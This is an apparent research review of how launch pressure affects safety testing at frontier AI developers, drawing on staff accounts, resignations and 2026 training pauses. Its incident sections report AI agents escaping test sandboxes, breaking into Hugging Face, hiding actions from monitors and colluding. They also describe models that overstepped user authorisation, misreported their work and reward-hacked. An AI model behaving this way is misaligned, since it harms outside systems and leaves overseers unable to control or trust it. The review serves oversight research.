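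People interviewed in 2019 repeatedly brought up rules and formal authority. They spoke well of internal review boards, ways to raise concerns with management, and processes that held teams to their promises. Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups recommended letting people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the veto for other reasons. This goes well beyond OpenAI's arrangement, in which leadership may reject its advisory group's recommendation. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and the exercise did not test whether a company could work with so many vetoes.

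Deng and colleagues found that review boards remained fairly rare and often lacked resources, clear authority or a place in the development process. They recommended building the checks into steps that a team must complete anyway, such as product reviews and the final decision to launch. One of the product managers described a small version of this at his company, which used a tool to record each dataset's source and licence. Once someone had approved the data, an approval number went into the product's record. Compliance staff could check it later, so the product team had a reason to do the work properly at the time.

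Practitioners also won support by appealing to the company's interests. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it after, and others asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. Customer requests also helped, as did regulation, even before it took effect. Formal hazard analysis was most common in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. However, several studies in the review pointed out that a company that acts only to protect its reputation may settle for visible measures that change little, and that it has no commercial reason to deal with harms its customers and the press are unlikely to notice.

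Better safety methods are less useful when teams lack time to apply them. Rismani and colleagues showed their interviewees two techniques from safety engineering. Failure mode and effects analysis lists each function of a system, the ways it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure, then scores the failures numerically to decide which to address first. System-theoretic process analysis maps how people and machines control one another to find actions that would be unsafe. The interviewees liked the structure of both techniques, but they could give only first impressions after introductions of about five minutes each. One product manager thought that engineers would not do this work themselves unless companies dramatically changed their incentives. In the smaller hazard-analysis study, someone had tried a new method at a company, which appreciated it but found it too complicated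 for the team's timeline.

One of the eight people in that study had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This gives staff a reason to speak up, but they receive nothing when a warning leads the company to fix the problem in time, which is the best outcome. A frontier developer would need a different rule, such as paying for a well-supported finding as soon as independent reviewers confirm it.

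### Few studies of frontier safety testers

Most of the 161 studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications or recommend products. Deng and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far the findings applied to the development of large generative models. They called for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the fast pace and high stakes might create problems that established technology companies don't have. Frontier developers have far more money than the startups in the review, so a lack of funds is a less convincing explanation for short tests there, though they may share the startups' sense of urgency.

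The 2022 interviews come closest to frontier work. Four of the six companies were large multinationals, and the participants had assessed several kinds of system, including large language models and image generators. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and before Anthropic adopted the first version of its safety framework. Someone who complained in 2019 that her company had no release review might now work at a developer that has one, so the older findings about missing procedures may be out of date. The findings about incentives are less dated, since product managers were still describing the same conflict several years later.

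People also chose whether to take part. Researchers often found interviewees through their own contacts and asked those people to suggest others. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this may have attracted people with an unusual interest in responsible AI, who are perhaps more likely to notice when it is neglected. The studies could also miss serious complaints, because employees who have them may be bound by confidentiality agreements or fear that their employers will identify them. Anonymity encourages people to speak, but it prevents readers from comparing an account with the company's records or hearing the manager's side.

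Some of the researchers had ties to the industry. Google funded the study of product managers, and an unnamed large Californian technology company helped recruit the interviewees after the researchers promised not to show it the data. Four of the safety-engineering study's seven authors were affiliated with Google, and five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research. Such ties can give researchers access that outsiders lack, and the results do not seem to have been more flattering to the companies because of them.

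A survey could ask frontier safety testers how many days they had to test their last model, how many they had requested, and whether a delay had ever affected someone's performance review. With answers from several companies, researchers could compare testers whose managers have launch targets with testers whose managers do not. Deng and colleagues favoured studies that follow teams over time, and regarded access to staff as a major obstacle. Access may be even harder to get at a frontier developer, where a safety team can be so small that colleagues would recognise the person behind an anonymous quotation.

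## Staff accounts of shortened testing and the companies' replies

Some safety staff at frontier developers have described launches to journalists, usually anonymously, and others have published their reasons for resigning. Several of them name the model and launch, details that most interview studies leave out, so the company can reply. The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI, possibly because it put its testers under more pressure than other developers did, or because more of its staff talked.

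### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that testers had to fit the framework's evaluations into a single week. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

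Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the launch had been stressful for the company's teams but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. One of these was the voice feature, which users would not get until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

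A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a fuller defence. He had realised in April that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to do it that way again. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

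GPT-4o is the best-supported case of shortened testing, because OpenAI's own staff confirmed that the tests took one week and that the schedule was tight. Fortune (2024) later reported nine days, which makes little difference. The two sides disagreed about whether the time was enough. The critics did not claim that GPT-4o was dangerous, and many employees had expected it to pass.

The fallback plan made it easier for testers to report a bad result, because one would not necessarily have delayed the launch. But the plan could help only with problems they noticed within the week. The schedule limited the time for the release review as well as the tests. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

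William Saunders, a research engineer, had left OpenAI that February, before the GPT-4o tests. He said in a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. His account suggests that GPT-4o was not the first case, but it is much less specific.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models.

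Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers might get less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was preparing to release. One person involved with o3 said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the new pace reckless. Some OpenAI researchers also thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

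OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. The following week, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that the descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day. Obsolete's account of the reply does not include a figure for how long testers had o3.

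Eight sources are better than three, and testers know how many days they had, but they may know much less about what other teams did. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up inside OpenAI that they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". So a tester could be right that she had only a few days and still not know about automated tests that ran longer. The comparison with GPT-4 also probably overstates the change for a typical tester, because it sets the longest time anyone had with GPT-4 against the shortest times for another model.

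A company can also save time by dropping a test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad that the company had updated its framework but criticised it for quietly removing a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky areas such as bioengineering. These tests take extra work, but they give a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

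### How much a short test could miss

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a model has one hidden problem, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, whether that is the first day or the hundredth. The time they need then follows an exponential distribution. If the average is 60 days, the chance of finding the problem within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60).

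Seven days of testing would find the problem 11% of the time, and 180 days would find it 95% of the time. If the model had ten such problems, a week of testing would find about one on average.

Nobody has measured the average time to discovery for a real model. The report that dangerous abilities in GPT-4 surfaced after two months is a single anecdote, and obvious faults can appear within minutes. Assuming a constant daily chance of finding a fault also overstates how much short tests find, since testers still learning how an unfamiliar model behaves will probably find less in their first week than in their fifth.

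If automated tests searched ten times as fast, the average time to find the problem would fall to six days, and a week of testing would find it 69% of the time. The tests would have to be about 26 times as fast for a week to match 180 days. OpenAI's reply is therefore plausible for anything a computer can check many times in parallel. However, automated tests mostly look for problems somebody has already thought of. For a problem that only a curious human would notice, the chance of finding it within a week would still be 11%.

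Developers can also start early by testing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Suppose testers spend 53 days on a checkpoint and seven on the final model. They would find the problem 63% of the time if it was present in the checkpoint, but only 11% if it appeared later in training. If half of all problems appeared later, testers would find 37% of them overall.

Borgmann writes in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short personal summary of the Financial Times report, that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of final models. If so, testers knew the released model less well than the time they spent testing suggests. The fallback plan for GPT-4o avoided this problem, because OpenAI would have released the earlier version itself.

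### The 20% promise

Safety teams can also lose computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

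Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the charge the same day. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

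It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team existed for about ten months, so at 5% a year it would have been due only about 4%. The refused requests are better evidence of low priority than the missing 20%, because they show that the team wanted more than it got.

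Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned to the company. Another said the team had been short from the start. Sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it a larger share of computing power. Safety work can therefore lose resources through internal politics, even when no launch is near.

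OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. Kahn does not report any reply from them about the 20%.

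### Departures from safety teams

About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months to August 2024, Fortune reported that October. Fortune (2024) had earlier named eight researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in early 2025 to work on healthcare. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in 2026, and Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's heads of safety leave.

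These departures are weak evidence of launch pressure, since people change jobs for many reasons and some moves were inside the company. OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela was excited about his new work, that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over its governance. Turnover can still weaken testing, whatever its cause. A new head has to learn how earlier tests worked and may have less influence than the last one when asking for a delay. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

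Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). He did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to maximise the time people spend using the product. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig objected to a commercial incentive that would not obviously shorten testing.

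Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* also lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the developers whose departing staff warned about safety and speed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that Musk later agreed with Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development. His support for an industry-wide slowdown doesn't answer complaints about how xAI treats safety work.

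### Working hours

In August 2026, the BBC published accounts of working conditions at several AI companies. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former technical employee of OpenAI, who had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, described regular "crisis meetings" and said people could suddenly lose their jobs after "super cut-throat" performance reviews. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered the BBC's questions. Meta workers said managers moved people onto AI teams with little warning, and a former employee said the only way to refuse was to quit. Meta declined to comment.

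The accounts describe how hard people worked, based on their memories of their own hours, and do not identify the speakers as safety testers. The description of performance reviews may be more relevant to safety than the hours. As in Austin's model of software deadlines, someone who fears losing her job after one bad review has a strong reason to hide a shortcut. A former employee writes in *Reflections on OpenAI*, on calv.info, that there is "no single OpenAI experience" and that research and product teams work to very different timescales. A 90-hour week in one team is therefore weak evidence of how other teams work.

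### The employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

People who resign may be unusually critical of their employers, so the views of those who stay also matter. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a call for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (Infobae, 2026) reports that hundreds of the signatures came from OpenAI and that the letter asked the government for rules that would slow development.

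The letter shows that concern about speed was common among people who still had jobs and equity to lose, but it is not evidence that any particular test was too short. The signatories' request for outside rules fits the race models, in which a company that slows down alone may lose. In September, Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI.

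Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large datasets. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no competitor would be as careful. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

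Coxon had worked at both companies and could compare them, but his job was to make models more capable, not to test them. He is therefore a better source on the pace of development than on what happened in release reviews. Two current Anthropic employees supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, confirmed that staff believe AI could kill everyone and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

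Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when these models go wrong. In an interview a week after Coxon resigned, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

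### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to judge safety work, because in three and a half years at OpenAI he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Explaining his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

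Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was not enough for agents that act in the world. He wanted AI companies to copy airports and nuclear plants, where one tired mechanic ticking the wrong box does not cause a disaster. This requires several layers of protection and, as People Matters quotes him, "careful, time-consuming planning", and a company that hurries from launch to launch has little time for either.

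Robinson also told the journalist Ezra Klein that work inside OpenAI was frantic and that staff were close to exhaustion. He said the company kept publishing warnings about its models while it continued to train and deploy them. He had considered staying to argue for change, but thought it nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. If he was right, a rushed process can persist because the people who might fix it don't have time.

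OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI had paused some training that summer. But this only partly answers Robinson's complaint that the company waits for problems to appear, because a company can stop promptly after an incident and still have been careless beforehand.

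Robinson's charge is harder to check than a claim about how many days testing lasted. He wrote that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and discuss culture, which an outsider cannot measure from a system card. He led the writing of the safety reports and probably saw how 12 sets of findings reached the public, but the people who ran the tests would know more about what they had left out.

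Some readers also questioned Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes commenters who wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they had kept or sold. Wealth doesn't make what Robinson said about OpenAI less accurate, but it does make speaking out easier, so the public may hear less from junior testers who still need their salaries.

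The same article reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers shortly before. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and damaged the trust its work depends on. Joshua Achiam, who had left his role as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets, but objected that the company had not said what kind of information was involved. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Even if they weren't, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to journalists.

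### A former Anthropic researcher's letter

In November 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter titled *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh (2026) argued that Anthropic's good intentions had become a source of pressure, because employees who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can then justify weakening a safety policy that would slow it down.

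He gave two examples of Anthropic changing its policies because of competition. It had removed its commitment to unilaterally pause developing more capable models under certain conditions. It had also decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it does not keep customers' data, and then reversed that decision. Neither example involves a shortened test, and the letter does not include internal documents showing why Anthropic made these choices.

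In the letter, Zarkesh also described a pressure separate from pay and deadlines. He thought that Anthropic had an "institutional incentive" to think badly of its competitors, because its reason for racing would weaken if they turned out to be responsible too. Enmity between teams made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and if Zarkesh is right, racing also increases that enmity. He wrote that he had not recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, which is a reason to treat reassurances from current staff with some caution.

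Zarkesh also credited Anthropic with costly decisions, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. On 2 December, Amodei announced further measures to slow development of the company's next model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*.

### Harm from shortened testing

Tracing a harm to shortened testing requires evidence that a released model had a fault, that the fault hurt someone, and that a longer test would probably have found it. The Washington Post's sources on GPT-4o described a rushed process but did not identify any fault that the testing had missed. The person who called the schedule for o3 reckless feared a future catastrophe.

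Even with a known accident, the last step is difficult because an investigator would have to estimate how hard the problem was to find, and people usually overestimate how obvious a fault was once they know about it. In the illustration above, a problem missed in seven days of testing would have a 94% chance of being found if testing continued to day 180, so the short test would deserve most of the blame. If the problem took 600 days to find on average, that chance would be only 25%.

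Scripps News reported in February 2026 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced explicit and antisemitic content shortly after product updates. Given the timing, it is reasonable to suspect that the testing was inadequate, but Scripps News did not report how long xAI tested the updates or whether anyone asked for more time. A company can also test a product for long enough, find the problem and release it anyway.

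OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and Robinson cited the break-in as a result of OpenAI's culture. The agents broke in during a safety test, so a longer test of the same kind might have given them more opportunities to escape. The barriers around the test failed. Haste could have weakened those barriers, as Robinson's argument implies, but investigators would need to know how much time the engineers had to build and check them to establish that.

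## Releases and training runs that were delayed or stopped

In 2026, frontier developers interrupted several training runs and gave up several releases because of safety problems, so launch dates do not always override safety concerns. These decisions are stronger evidence when a company acted only on a worrying test result than when its models had already broken into someone else's computers, because the break-in left it less choice.

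### Stops that followed an incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI halted work on its research computers that involved a frontier model able to run code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

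*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It does not say when the run had stopped. If it stopped on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the hold lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI presented all this as a company decision and did not name the people who made it.

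OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a company that investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. The expanded monitoring may cost more over time, since OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI continued working on products for customers during the pause.

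On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused some training.

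Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, until it had added safeguards such as a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk training environments (graded tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the pause or say who ordered it.

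OpenAI had another stoppage in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions that should have kept it offline, and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The rule covered only the most serious alerts, so this delay may not have broken it.

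OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

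The flaws are evidence that the September pause gave staff time for useful work. It is less clear that 11 days were enough. On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

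### Stops that came before any known harm

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer shelving a planned release because of test results. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

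Jain also said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to give up on difficult tasks, but the persistence that makes an agent useful can also take it past its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find out what had made the model worse in these respects and keep refining it, but mentions no new launch date. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

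The decision probably harmed OpenAI's business less than withdrawing a wholly new model would have, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and customers already had a strong model. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. A harder test would be a model that served customers well but endangered other people.

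GPT-6 Astra came closer to that test, because some customers would pay for the hacking ability that led OpenAI to slow its development in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The company used some of the time to make the model harder to misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

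Both Astra decisions came soon after an incident, although neither model was involved in one. A company that has just had to explain a break-in has more reason to be cautious, and its customers and investors are more likely to accept a delay. The stops before the summer of 2026 are therefore better evidence of what developers do without that pressure.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone could download and run once released, a week before its planned release. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and that nobody could recall the model once it was out, according to a TechCrunch report that Liberal.gr republished in Greek. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a competing open model the same day. OpenAI had already delayed its model by a month for reasons apparently unrelated to safety, and one of its vice presidents said the second delay was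 partly because the company wanted to be proud of the model in every respect. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, less than four weeks after announcing the second delay.

Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing its task. The model was writing notes in its code to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

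A larger interruption followed in April, when Anthropic froze all additions and changes to its training environments for about a month, though training could continue. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company's systems could check them, and software errors had let some runs train on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them.

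Anthropic's security team also directed a company-wide effort that spring, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. People could return to their old jobs only when their team had met strict criteria, which most teams did by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, the work took about 25 years of engineering time. The effort is unusually good evidence that a control function such as security can override a product schedule, though its main purpose was to protect Anthropic's own systems, which has obvious commercial value.

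There is less information about Meta. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Without a published finding, a named decision-maker or an original release date, the delay is weak evidence of how Meta weighs safety against its schedule.

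### Whether workload or schedule contributed to the incidents

After resigning, David Robinson blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's hurried culture. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists other causes and does not include workload or schedule among them. According to OpenAI, its models cheated on tasks, kept trying impossible ones, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals. The company also said that it had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests, and that its staff responded poorly to early warnings.

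Pressure could most easily have played a part in the poor response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team inside OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI spent two days on repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents got back onto the internet the next day.

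These facts could mean that the company was rushed or that its staff did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI's explanation is closer to the second. To tell which is right, an investigator would have to ask the on-call staff how many alerts they were handling and what would have happened to them if they had stopped the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident focuses on technical lessons and postpones a fuller review of how the company responds to such warnings.

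METR and Redwood Research did not investigate the workload of OpenAI's staff either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, whether the test encouraged misbehaviour, and how the agents acted, collaborated, reasoned and hid what they did. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs were outside the scope. The lack of findings about workload is therefore not evidence that workload was harmless.

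Anthropic came closer to naming pace as a cause. It suspected that remaining flaws in its training environments had contributed to its own incidents, and some of those flaws dated from when it was producing environments faster than it checked them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. To test the effect of unchecked environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

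That experiment supports one step in the argument, that faulty training tasks can lead to harmful behaviour. It used 80 faulty environments, a much higher concentration than in any normal training, so it doesn't show how far the faults that slipped through in spring affected the models involved in July. Anthropic also did not explain why its staff were producing environments so quickly. The reason may have been a launch target or better tools for making them.

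### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can choose to stop a launch while reserving the right to proceed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

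To relax its safeguards under this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has really changed the risk, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, judge that doing so would not add meaningfully to the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. Relaxing them quietly would therefore breach the framework, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

Companies can also repeat this reasoning one after another. In an invented example, one company's careless release creates a 10% yearly risk of a severe attack, and each later company adds half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each can call its addition small, but after four additions the risk is 12%, and the next company compares its addition with that higher figure. The requirement to stay safer than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

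After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The commitment includes no condition about rivals, but OpenAI decides what risk is unacceptable and could take competitors into account when it does.

Anthropic changed its policy in the same direction in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a report by TIME, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

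Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is coherent, but accepting it removes the commitment when pressure is greatest. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most the leader would have to slow down, and in a close race each company could sincerely believe that another was ahead. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic relies more on the public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

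The pauses at both companies show that a weaker written promise does not always lead to less cautious conduct. Anthropic froze its training environments two months after dropping the pledge. The written promise matters more when stopping would be very expensive, because staff who want to stop can then point to a rule their leaders have already accepted.

### The argument for coordinated pacing

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, and pacing across the field, which requires governments and companies to coordinate. Dario Amodei argued for field-wide pacing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside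 evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

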